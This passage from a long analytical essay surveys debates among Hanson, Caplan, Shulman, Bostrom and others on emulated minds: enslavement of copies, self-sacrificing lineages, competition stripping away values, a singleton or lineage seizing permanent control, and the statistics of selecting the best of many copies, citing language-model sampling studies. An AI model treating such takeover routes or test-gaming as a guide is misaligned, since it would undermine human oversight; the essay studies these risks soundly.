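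Hanson has the better evidence, but most of it comes from free workers, while Caplan is asking about owners who can choose, test and threaten as they like. Hanson's position is also in some tension with his 1994 paper, in which lenders look for pliable people. The two positions are compatible, because a person could accept low pay and hardship and still show plenty of initiative at work, but that doesn't establish how often those traits go together.

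### Slavery and the test copies

In July 2016 Caplan explained why he expected digital people to be enslaved. Most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose, out of self-interest, which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Not knowing how much each worker can do normally gives employers one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves. Copying would remove that reason, because an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then demand the same of every other copy under threat of terrible pain. Caplan sees little reason for this control to weaken later, since the slaves would be bred for docility like farm animals. He doubts that they would be conscious and, assuming they would not be, considers the outcome very good for humans.

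Here the employer uses the trial copies to measure what a mind can do under pressure, and may never make more copies of any of them. The method would work best where output is easy to count and the job is the same each time. It would work less well for a contract lawyer with an unusual client, because she could say that this contract is harder than the ones in the test, and her owner would need another lawyer to check.

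Hanson had made a related point in *The Future of Slavery*, the post that Caplan was answering. Slave owners used pain and close control for work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton, but they gave slaves in complex jobs more discretion and often let them keep part of their earnings. Hanson thinks most digital people would have complex jobs, and that an investor could collect nearly as much from them through debt as through ownership, without damaging their motivation. He also argues in the book that low wages leave a slave owner little to take. This is not quite right on his own figures, because if pay is twice the cost of running a worker, half of it is surplus, although some of that has to repay her training.

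He also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the scans used to make the first digital people would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He expects the first volunteers to be well-paid people at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery.

Hanson's history of slavery is less secure. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of his statements wrong and others contestable, and disputes a passage that puts slaves at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. In 1860 the share in the southern slave states was about a third. The percentages matter less than Hanson's passing concession that, if slavery were legal and an owner enslaved even one productive digital person, copies of her could fill a whole slave sector. Treating the original volunteers carefully would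 not prevent this once someone willing to enslave them had obtained a single saved state.

Their last exchange was about why owners would want docility at all. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan gave a simple reason: docile slaves are more profitable, because their owners need not spend anything on frightening them. Hanson answered in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be such a priority only if slaves rebelled often and at great cost. In that case slavery is expensive, and if owners prevent rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, they lose creativity and initiative. Free workers would have the advantage either way. This is a good answer for jobs like designing a cooling system, but a weaker one for routine work, where initiative is worth little. Neither man persuaded the other, and Caplan repeated at a public debate that autumn that employers would scan only the most docile,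 according to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*

### Tax, integrate and diversify

In 1994 Hanson expected voters to be alarmed by "machine-people" with strange values who competed for their jobs. Voters might demand a ban, but without a world government or strong treaties some country would go ahead anyway. *The Age of Em* adds that strong global coordination could keep copying in check, though it would require a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Hanson also thinks delay would make matters worse, because hardware would become cheaper in the meantime. The change would then be more sudden, and the first people scanned would have a bigger lead.

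If politicians have to act, he would rather they taxed digital people and their copies and gave the money to those who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without digital people. He admits that political systems often fail to identify the losers and that, counted per copy, the tax takes from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

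He warns against making the tax especially heavy, because he thinks peace depends on including digital people in ordinary society. He writes that short people could in theory rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, because some of their best friends are tall and they know another group might be next. Wars and revolts are more common between groups that live apart. He would therefore let digital people live and work among humans, and trade and borrow through the same institutions. He thinks it would be unwise to banish them to space or the seas, or to treat them as property.

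Hanson advises individuals not to depend on their wages. An economy full of copies would be richer in total even as pay collapsed, so people who owned shares in the firms that lend to digital people could stop working and still grow richer, while those whose only asset was a profession would lose most of what they had. He suggests buying mutual funds and real estate, finding ways to trade a fraction of one's future earnings for other assets, and otherwise saving more. He gives the same advice for a world in which AI arrives first.

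A later post on Overcoming Bias turns this advice into a form of insurance. Suppose a share in a global index fund costs $100. A broker splits it into two certificates, one that becomes the share if robots take most jobs by a certain date and one that becomes the share if they don't. Together the certificates are always worth one share, so the broker takes no risk. If the first kind sells for $5, a worker can buy 2,000 for $10,000. If robots do take most jobs by that date, she owns 2,000 shares, worth $200,000 at the original price. Investors who doubt that this will happen buy the other kind at a small discount to the share price.

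All of this has value only if human property survives. In his June review, Caplan pointed out that fast digital people would live through millennia in one human year. If each of their generations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing what humans own, the chance of a seizure within that year would be around 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two in human time, and says he can tell us little about what would happen to humans after that.

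## The view that selection would favour self-sacrificing groups or strip away human values

Hanson relies on contracts, lenders and courts to stop the copies in a lineage from undercutting one another. Shulman thinks some lineages could prevent this without them. He calls these lineages "superorganisms", meaning that each copy is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive. He argues that superorganisms would probably come to dominate any unregulated population of digital people, and that a ban in one country would not prevent this for long.

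Six years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) had raised a bleaker possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution*, that competition among minds that can copy themselves could gradually remove enjoyment, and perhaps consciousness as well.

### Why copies that accept deletion could win

After the contest to design a cooling system, the 99 losing engineers still occupy computers. If they accept deletion, their employer can immediately use those computers to run copies of the winner. If they refuse, the employer has to keep paying to run them or overcome the resistance of 99 capable people who know its systems. Restarting a worker from her best moment, or training thousands of copies over several generations, would leave far more copies to dispose of.

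If copies refuse deletion, retiring them to a slower speed would reduce the firm's costs but not eliminate them. Suppose the firm runs one three-day contest after another, each with 100 engineers at ten times human speed, and every loser retires to a thousandth of human speed at a thousandth of the cost. After ten years there are about 120,000 retirees, who together use as much computing as 120 engineers at human speed. Each contest uses as much as 1,000, so by then retirement adds 12 percent to the firm's computing bill. A rival whose losers accept deletion avoids that expense.

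Shulman also expects a superorganism's members to be easier to trust. An employer could examine one saved state at length, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and would then know what every copy started from it would want at first. Experience would change the copies in different ways, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much.

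Loyalty would also help a lineage profit from what it learns. Hanson pointed out that a lineage can recover the cost of training only if it limits its own numbers. Patents and copyrights could help, but employers would have an enormous incentive to pirate such workers, because labour would be most of their costs. Loyal copies would limit their own numbers without a court having to enforce the limit. Loyalty would also address the worry about defectors raised by a reader of Hanson's blog, because a copy who puts the group first would not undercut it to escape deletion, provided that her loyalty lasts when she faces deletion herself.

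Some people alive today may already have suitable values. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Other people believe that they survive in any mind sufficiently like their own. Training could strengthen such attitudes, and even a fairly selfish founder would have a reason to use it. Suppose she cares only about her future selves and is about to split into two copies. She cares equally about both, so it would serve her goals best if each copy cared about the other as much as about itself.

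Shulman then relies on Hanson's account of wages. If pay just covers the cost of running a worker, a lineage with a modest advantage can pay more for hardware than the others can afford. Suppose a computer rents for $100 a week, which is all an ordinary copy can earn on it, while a member of a superorganism earns $110. If the superorganism spends everything it earns on renting computers, it grows by 10 percent a week. Starting with 1 percent of a fixed stock of computers, it could rent all of them within a year, and its rivals would have no spare income to outbid it.

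This step is weaker if pay stays well above running costs. Hanson put almost all wages within about a factor of four of those costs, so some copies could have income to spare. A copy who earned twice what she needed could match a 10 percent higher bid and live a little less comfortably. She could not match the bid of a rival several times as productive, which Shulman thinks is possible on short tasks. Shulman's argument also applies only to copies who depend on wages, since a copy who owned shares in the hardware would get richer as rents rose.

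### Why a national ban might not last

A government could try to forbid all this. Shulman thinks the ban might be difficult to enforce without digital police officers, and the government might want to draw them from a superorganism so that their values stay stable. He is more worried about competition from abroad. On the growth estimates he uses, economies might double every few weeks, so a small difference in growth would soon become a large difference in power. If one country doubled its output every three weeks, and an equally large country with a strict ban doubled every four, the first would be about 20 times as large as the second after a year. The second might repeal its ban to keep up. If it didn't, the first could spread its values through influence or force.

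Shulman adds that a society of superorganisms could be much more willing to go to war. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by people who care mainly about themselves. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. For the self-concerned population that would be a disaster, since each person would face a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganisms would regard it as no worse than the deletions and replacements of an ordinary day. They could build new hardware from the spoils and fill it with copies. If their population doubled every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks.

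The example shows how selflessness could weaken deterrence, but it doesn't establish that superorganisms would start wars. A third power could attack during those ten weeks, and a group that cares more about its aims than its members would still risk failing at those aims. The difference between the two populations also depends on how people regard backups. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that retaliation would do little to deter any digital attacker who could restart the dead from saved copies. If self-concerned citizens counted a restart as survival, they too might accept the exchange.

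### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He divided the paper into two claims: that evolution in general leads to superorganisms, and that brain emulation in particular makes them cheap to create and very useful.

Against the general claim, Hanson argues that shared values have been hard to maintain on a large scale. Successful species and organizations often enforce them within a brain, team or firm, but achieve much less across a species, nation or the world. He thinks a mind's values may be hard to separate from the rest of it, whereas he suspects that Shulman pictures them as a small file that is very easy to copy. If they are hard to separate, the values of different parts of a large system may diverge as those parts adapt to different circumstances, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Even agents with identical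 values can coordinate badly. Hanson concludes that digital people would at most form somewhat larger organizations than humans do, and that there is no reason to expect one that covers the world.

That is a good reply to anyone who expects a single superorganism to absorb everyone else, but Shulman's main argument doesn't need one. If a thousand superorganisms of a million copies each outbid all the self-concerned workers, he is right about who would make up the population. Where he discusses a world-spanning order, distinct superorganisms reach it through jointly enforced treaties, so they would not all need the same values.

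Hanson's objection about learning applies to superorganisms of any size. A group that keeps resetting its members to one saved state loses whatever they have learned since. If one engineer spends a year on pumps and another spends it on wiring, nobody may know how to merge the two minds afterwards. The copy who is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. *Superintelligence* contains a partial answer, in which copies of one versatile person go through different training programs and the group keeps a template of each. The members would then have different skills, though not different talents. However, each new template would need its own loyalty tests, and because the templates would have had different experiences, the group would lose some unity with every specialty it added.

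Hanson also argues that the extra loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams. This too bears directly on Shulman's argument, but it is inferred from the past rather than measured. People evolved among relatives and strangers, not exact copies of themselves, so past evolution may not show whether greater devotion to copies makes a mind less agile.

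Hanson's strongest objection is that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. Farmers have long managed without belonging to a superorganism, even though they faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough. A digital person could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism. Lineages will need courts anyway, to stop outsiders from robbing or enslaving their members, and using the same courts inside a lineage would cost little more.

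How well this works depends largely on the law about deletion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that superorganisms would have a particularly strong advantage where the law forbids deleting copies against their will. Under such a law, ordinary employers would have to pay forever for workers they no longer needed, while a superorganism could try out variations of its workers and keep only the most productive. If courts enforced terms that the original had agreed to, ordinary lineages could do nearly the same, and the superorganism would save only the costs of supervising workers and dealing with resistance. This is awkward for Karnofsky's scenario, in which every copy has full rights and owes its creator nothing, because a law meant to protect copies who want to live would give an economic advantage to lineages whose copies don't mind being deleted.

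In a note added to his post, Hanson accepts that many copies of one intensely trained worker would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He and Shulman still disagree about how much better. For contract law or cooling systems, ordinary contracts could well be enough. Shulman has the better case in politics, piracy and war, where courts are least able to help.

### Minds without consciousness or enjoyment

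Shulman's superorganisms might still lead lives that most people would recognize as human. Bostrom considers what could happen if competition kept changing minds after that. He argues against the belief that evolution will lead somewhere good because it has so far. Much of that record may be luck. If life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, people would still find themselves on one of the others and see an unbroken run of success in their past. Even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out his two scenarios, not that they are likely.

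He calls the first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. Researchers learn to isolate the faculties of digital minds and connect parts of one mind to parts of others. Parts that follow a common standard are more productive because they can work with more partners. A digital lawyer might start buying her arithmetic from a specialist firm, then her prose, and finally the decisions about her own life. People who kept all their faculties would be like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and they would lose ground to those who outsourced. Eventually there might be no complete minds left, and the economy would be intricate and extremely productive but have no conscious beings to benefit from it.

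Minds may not be so easy to split into separate faculties. A faculty for mathematics may have to be compatible with the faculty for language, and both with whatever makes the decisions. Something like a human mind would then remain the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it, because human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, which software would not have.

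In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship no longer help anyone to multiply. The fittest workers do nothing except intense, repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure." Such a world would contain very little that makes life worth living.

One reason for hope is that people and animals do many things that look useless, some of which biologists explain as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, and perhaps only a capable mind could write poetry. Bostrom doubts that this would protect art in a digital population. Many such displays attract mates, which copies do not need. An auditor could verify a worker's abilities directly, just as a bank checks a borrower's statements instead of judging his wealth by his watch. Some hard-to-fake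 signals are also not worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

People today don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom describes this as a temporary imbalance, because human preferences evolved in other conditions and haven't adapted to birth control and welfare programs. He notes that groups with very high birth rates do expand, such as the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and averaged nine children per woman. Like Hanson, he expects this kind of selection to work much faster among digital people, whose numbers could double in days.

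### Who could steer the selection?

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who remain conscious and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. Their rivals give up anything that doesn't help them to multiply. If these rivals outcompete them, the eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out, or survive indefinitely with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

For example, suppose the two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year. The rivals reinvest everything, while the eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of their return on music and holidays, so their wealth grows by 9 percent. After 100 years the eudaemonic agents are more than 5,000 times richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 50 to 29 percent. After 500 years it is about 1 percent. Bostrom would call even this a disaster, since the rivals would use up resources that could have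 supported good lives. He allows, though, that such rivals could be beneficial on balance if they made the whole economy large enough. One percent of an enormous economy might pay for far more good lives than all of a small one.

He considers two remedies. The first is to prevent minds of the wrong kind from arising. Exact copying and error checks could stop random mutations, but minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine with parts of others. Preventing those changes might require a completely static society. Even without them, some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to multiply faster. The second is to change which minds do well, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole minds that enjoy their lives. Outsourcing would continue where it brought the greatest returns.

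People who value such minds could in principle pay for them without any tax, but Bostrom gives several reasons why this might fail. Powerful rivals could steal from eudaemonic agents or persuade governments to favour the rivals' interests. The agents' values could drift. Each person might also leave others to pay, knowing that her contribution would make almost no difference to whether such minds existed in the distant future.

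Action by one country would not be enough either. A country that taxed joyless, efficient workers to support happier ones would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and would eventually lose its influence or drop the policy. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order in which a single independent power makes decisions at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that secured its own survival. It would not have to run people's lives or forbid experiments, because it could step in later if an experiment went wrong.

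### The account in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* describes the digital workforce more fully. Employers start and stop copies as demand changes, and many copies live for only one subjective day. A few trainees run for years with coaches and evaluators, and the best of them become templates for millions of copies a day. This is close to Karnofsky's procedure. A typical copy wakes up rested and remembers graduating at the top of its class. It isn't much troubled that it will end that evening, because trainers wouldn't have picked a template who was troubled by the prospect.

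Bostrom leaves open whether such workers would be happy, even in comfortable virtual surroundings. Employers would choose whatever mood produced the most work, and he sees no way to tell whether that would be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

An online reading group discussed this chapter of the book in *Superintelligence 18*. One passage suggests that investors could copy compliant workers until they had people who gave any surplus pay back to their owners. A participant, apparently Hanson, called this fanciful because wages near subsistence would leave hardly anything to give back. He said employers would only need people willing to make copies who will earn little, and that a large share of the population may be willing. Someone else answered that people facing starvation would agree to much worse, including extensive experiments on their minds. If both are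 right, employers might not need to select for docility, but copies could still end up on terrible terms.

The reading group's page also quotes a more basic objection from Hanson. Foragers criticized the way farmers lived, and farmers criticized industrial society. People today may recoil from their digital descendants in the same way, and he advises them to look closely at how those descendants see their own lives before disowning them. He doesn't say that anyone who still objects afterwards is wrong. This is sensible advice about hard-working copies who enjoy their work, but it doesn't apply to the Mindless Outsourcers, because no one is left whose point of view we could consider.

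### Does good living have to lose?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, separates two problems that Bostrom's argument combines. One is races that leave every competitor worse off. *What is a Singleton?*, another paper by Bostrom, gives the example of a race to colonize space that would burn up the resources the colonists were competing for. Carlsmith thinks such races have a solution in principle, because all the competitors would gain from an agreement to slow down. They might not need a world government if they could make credible commitments to each other.

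The problem is harder when good values are themselves a handicap, but often they wouldn't be, because someone with good values can copy a ruthless rival's strategy and spend the winnings differently. In the example above, the eudaemonic agents could reinvest everything for 500 years and hold their concerts afterwards, and their share would never fall. But they would have to keep wanting concerts through centuries of saving. Carlsmith also distinguishes the workers from those whose values the workers serve. If unconscious software does the arithmetic for a conscious lawyer, nothing of value is lost. The danger in Bostrom's first scenario is that eventually there might be no conscious beings left for the software to serve.

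This defence fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents who only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do that, and nobody could bargain with the locust, because consuming resources is its goal. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition from such agents, even though imposing limits has risks. A commenter on the talk was less worried, and guessed there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that guess, doing nothing about locusts would still lose about a fifth of the future's expected value.

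Hanson agrees with Bostrom about what controlling evolution would take, but he opposes doing it. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post, he writes that the only way to stop selection for reproduction is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl, which would need a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks such a civilization would risk slowly rotting while it clung to its old values, and could keep those values only until it met expanding aliens. This is a fair warning about a government that freezes everything, but it has less force against the one Bostrom proposes, which would tax some kinds of mind and subsidize others while allowing new ones to appear.

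Another participant in the reading group proposed a milder solution, which was to treat each lineage as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income however many copies it made. Lineages that copied themselves recklessly would then impoverish only their own members. Someone else replied that somebody would still have to protect thrifty lineages from more aggressive ones, and that a power strong enough to do so everywhere would already be a singleton.

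### The trade-off

Shulman takes from Bostrom two ways brain emulation could permanently ruin the future: a group with bad values could take over the world, or unrestrained competition could remove what people value. He argues that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which raises the risk of such a takeover and lowers the risk from competition.

They make it easier because a government could staff its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one saved state, and replace them before their loyalties drifted. It could then protect a liberal democratic constitution or, in Shulman's words, create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". At the end of his 2004 paper, Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He treats whether to work towards a singleton now as a separate question from whether one would be needed in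 the end.

Refusing to form a singleton would be dangerous too. Shulman expects every lineage to feel pressure to experiment on its members' minds, because any useful gain in productivity would let it expand enormously, while falling behind would leave it unable to pay for its hardware. If a change made workers faster but increased the risk of insanity or altered their values, competitors might all have to adopt it. Digital people who foresaw this would have good reason to give up some independence. But their values could already have become quite inhuman by the time they managed to agree, and a singleton would then preserve those values.

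In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon stresses how much could depend on who develops emulation first. If one project were four years ahead and its digital people ran a thousand times faster than humans, it would have four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures. A single lineage could also use a lead like that to take over, through the economy or by hacking. Salamon thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but she is unsure whether anyone could develop it before other kinds of advanced AI arrive.

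Shulman advises choosing, testing and educating the first digital people for benevolence, before competition has had time to change them. Superorganisms descended from them might then form a singleton with values closer to human ones. The plan depends heavily on testing, because any flaw testers missed in a saved state would be present in every official, soldier and police officer copied from it.

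## How much better the best of many copies would be

Selection would speed up Karnofsky's growth loop, or give Shulman's superorganisms an advantage, only if the best copy were clearly better than the others. We can estimate the difference with elementary statistics.

### The best of many independent attempts

Suppose the weights of the engineer's cooling systems follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 kilograms and a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. If her employer collects ten independent designs, the lightest will weigh about 54 kilograms on average, or 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The lightest of 100 will weigh about 50 kilograms (2.51 standard deviations), the lightest of 1,000 about 47 (3.24) and the lightest of 10,000 about 45 (3.85). Statisticians call this average for the best result the expected maximum.

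To derive it, measure quality on a scale where the average attempt scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one attempt scores below x. The best of n attempts scores below x only if all of them do, and for independent attempts the chance of that is Φ(x)^n. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected maximum, an integral that also appears in *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

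E(n) = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. No simple formula gives the exact answer for every n, so people compute it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several methods and gives an upper bound, √(2 ln n). The bound is too high for small groups (3.03 for 100 attempts, against a true value of 2.51), but it shows why returns diminish. Squaring the number of attempts, from 100 to 10,000, multiplies the bound by only 1.41. In the engineer's case, saving another 5 kilograms would take 300,000 engineer-days instead of 3,000.

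The blogger tsvibt's rule of thumb in *The power of selection* is that the best of n attempts is about as good as a result that one attempt in n would reach. The best of a million attempts is therefore a one-in-a-million result, about 4.7 standard deviations above average.

### Copies are more alike than strangers

These figures would apply to 100 strangers from the same profession. Copies of one engineer have the same talent, education and blind spots, so their results should differ less. Let ρ be the shared variance, the fraction of the variance in strangers' results that is due to traits all copies of one mind share. Copies differ only in the remaining 1 − ρ, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), so the expected gain from keeping the best copy is √(1 − ρ) × E(n). tsvibt derives the same square-root rule for choosing among genomes when only some of the relevant genes are known.

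If ρ is 0.75, the square root of 1 − ρ is 0.5, and the best of 100 copies is 1.25 standard deviations better than the average copy instead of 2.51. An employer can lower ρ by giving each copy a different approach or different training. Nobody can measure ρ for digital people yet. The closest evidence comes from AI models, which developers can already run many times from the same starting state.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

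Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the earlier study had compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request look alike even when their ideas differ, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs also score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river, though the rest included many less common images, such as glaciers and candles. Rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied, which is encouraging for an employer who plans to give each copy different instructions.

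Neither study had human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 prompts in 13 languages and collected 50 answers to every prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. About three people had already answered each prompt. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Answers from the same model were also more alike than answers from different people when measured by two other similarity programs and by a simple count of shared strings of characters. The study could not compare these figures with one person answering the same question repeatedly from the same state of mind, because nobody can do that without a saved state.

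None of these scores is an estimate of ρ, because how alike two designs look doesn't determine how close their weights are. Two designs described in nearly the same words could differ by 10 kilograms. Copies might also diverge more over a month of separate work than in a single short answer. Still, the results support the expectation that copies of one mind would explore less than the same number of strangers.

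### Choosing whom to copy

When copies are this similar, the choice of whom to copy matters a great deal. If ρ is 0.75, the part of the variation due to the person has a standard deviation of about 0.87. If an employer could judge that part accurately from the records of 100 engineers and copied the best of them, her copies would start 2.17 standard deviations above average. Choosing the best of 100 copies could then add at most another 1.25 standard deviations.

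South Korean researchers have tried something similar with dogs. In *Health and temperaments of cloned working dogs*, Kim, Oh and colleagues describe seven clones of an outstanding drug-detection Labrador that worked for the Korean customs service. One clone broke a leg, and the other six passed the selection test for detector dogs, compared with one of four conventionally bred dogs. If cloning made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 30 trials. The result is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and Kim, Oh and colleagues took part in the cloning themselves. *Dog Cloning For Special Forces*, a decision analysis, concludes that cloning elite dogs could pay unless training is extremely cheap or the relevant traits are barely heritable.

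Cloned dogs inherit genes but not training, so the dogs cloned for customs work in South Korea still went through 16 months of training, according to Scientific American's *Cloned dogs sniff out contraband in South Korea*. A digital engineer's copies would already have her training, but they would also have less room than cloned puppies to turn out differently from one another.

### Imperfect tests

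So far the employer has always known which copy is best. With an exam on fluid dynamics, he has only an estimate. Suppose test scores among the copies have a correlation of r with true quality. A copy who scores one standard deviation above the others is then on average only r standard deviations better than them. The expected gain becomes:

gain = r × √(1 − ρ) × E(n)

The table shows the gain in standard deviations of quality among strangers, with ρ at 0.75.

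| Attempts | Independent strangers, perfect test | Copies, perfect test | Copies, test with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 1.16 |

With 100 copies, the gain is about 0.75 standard deviations. How much that adds to output depends on how much workers in the trade differ. In the earlier growth example, the selected copy produced 20 percent more than the rest. A gain of 0.75 standard deviations would be enough to produce that difference if one standard deviation among engineers were worth about 27 percent of average output. Running 10,000 copies would raise the gain to 1.16 standard deviations, which is about 55 percent larger but takes 100 times the computing.

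Better testing can be a cheaper way to improve the result than making more copies. An exam that correlates 0.6 with quality among these copies would correlate about 0.83 among strangers, because the same errors matter less when candidates differ more. Averaging four such exams per copy would also raise the correlation among the copies to 0.83, as long as the exams' errors were independent. The gain from 100 copies would then be 1.04 standard deviations, which the employer would need more than 2,000 copies to match with a single exam. More exams would not help if they all had the same fault, such as favouring neat drawings, or if a copy could learn to game them.

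The copy that scores highest on a test will often not be the best one. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a test needs a correlation of about 0.78 with quality to have an even chance of identifying the best of ten candidates, and about 0.91 for the best of 100. Even a test with a correlation of 0.95 will almost never find the best of a million. This shouldn't matter much to an employer, because a very good copy is nearly as useful as the best, and the expected quality of the top scorer keeps rising as candidates are added.

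### Problems that are either solved or not

A proof either works or it doesn't, so making more copies raises the chance of finding one that works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, 10 copies have about a 10 percent chance, 100 have about a 63 percent chance, and 1,000 are almost certain to succeed. If the proof requires a branch of mathematics that the engineer doesn't know and couldn't work out in the time available, p is 0 and more copies won't help.

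An employer usually doesn't know p in advance, and this makes the formula too optimistic. Suppose half of a firm's problems have a 2 percent chance of being solved per attempt, and the engineer can't solve the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 copies will solve only 43 percent of the problems, and no number of copies will solve more than 50 percent.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed 256 answers from a small 2024 language model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. About 27 percent of single answers were right. If every problem had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have solved 99.8 percent of them, but 256 attempts produced at least one right answer for only 88 percent. The model's success rate on each problem barely changed from one batch of attempts to another, so the shortfall came from differences in difficulty between the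 problems. Today's models would do much better on these problems, but harder problems could produce the same shortfall.

Some of the problems that every copy fails to solve may still be solvable. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, there is an 8 percent chance that 256 attempts will all fail. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success rates on difficult items can be extremely small and therefore hard to estimate. An employer who has seen hundreds of copies fail therefore has to decide whether to pay for thousands more or find a different engineer.

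Bay and Yearick use a simple model in which the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts falls in proportion to n^−α. A smaller α means that more of the problems are very hard. If α is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also use power laws to describe success over repeated attempts, the first on a programming benchmark.

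A right answer among many attempts is of little use if nobody can recognize it. In Bay and Yearick's data, picking the most common of the 256 answers gave the right one for only 45 percent of the problems, and voting hardly improved after about 64 attempts. The answers were concentrated on a few possibilities, and on a typical problem they were only as varied as if they had been split evenly among about 13. Where the most common answer was wrong, more attempts only made it more certain to win the vote. In an older set of grade-school problems they also examined, with 10,000 attempts at each, a larger model found a right answer to practically every problem, but voting picked it for only 87 percent.

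The engineer's employer can weigh cooling systems, so he doesn't need a vote. But if he asks 100 copies whether the firm should leave the cooling business, and 80 say yes, he has mainly learned what this engineer tends to think. Another 900 copies would not correct a mistake that was already in her saved state.

### When a few results are enormously better

Under a normal distribution, even the best of 10,000 attempts is not extremely far above the average. Some kinds of work have heavier tails, so a few results are many times more valuable than the rest. This can happen when quality depends on several factors multiplied together. For example, an invention might need a good idea, sound engineering and a large market, and be worth little if any one is missing.

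One distribution with this shape is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates a case where the median result is 1, and finds that the best of 10,000 averages about 49.7. That is 30 times the mean and about 22 standard deviations above it, compared with 3.85 for the normal distribution.

Shared variance reduces the gain here too. If copies share three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of value, the best of 100 copies would produce about three and a half times as much value as a typical copy, and the best of 10,000 about seven times as much. These gains are still large, and they make a stronger case for running many copies than the gains under a normal distribution do. But an employer may have to choose a winner long before anyone knows what an invention is worth, and some copies may win such a contest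 by being reckless.

### What the winner's copies would inherit

If a copy of an engineer designs a good cooling system by luck, the employer can still manufacture it for years, whether or not she could do as well again. Luck matters when the employer makes 40 copies of her for other jobs, because they will inherit her skill and her memory of what worked, but not her luck.

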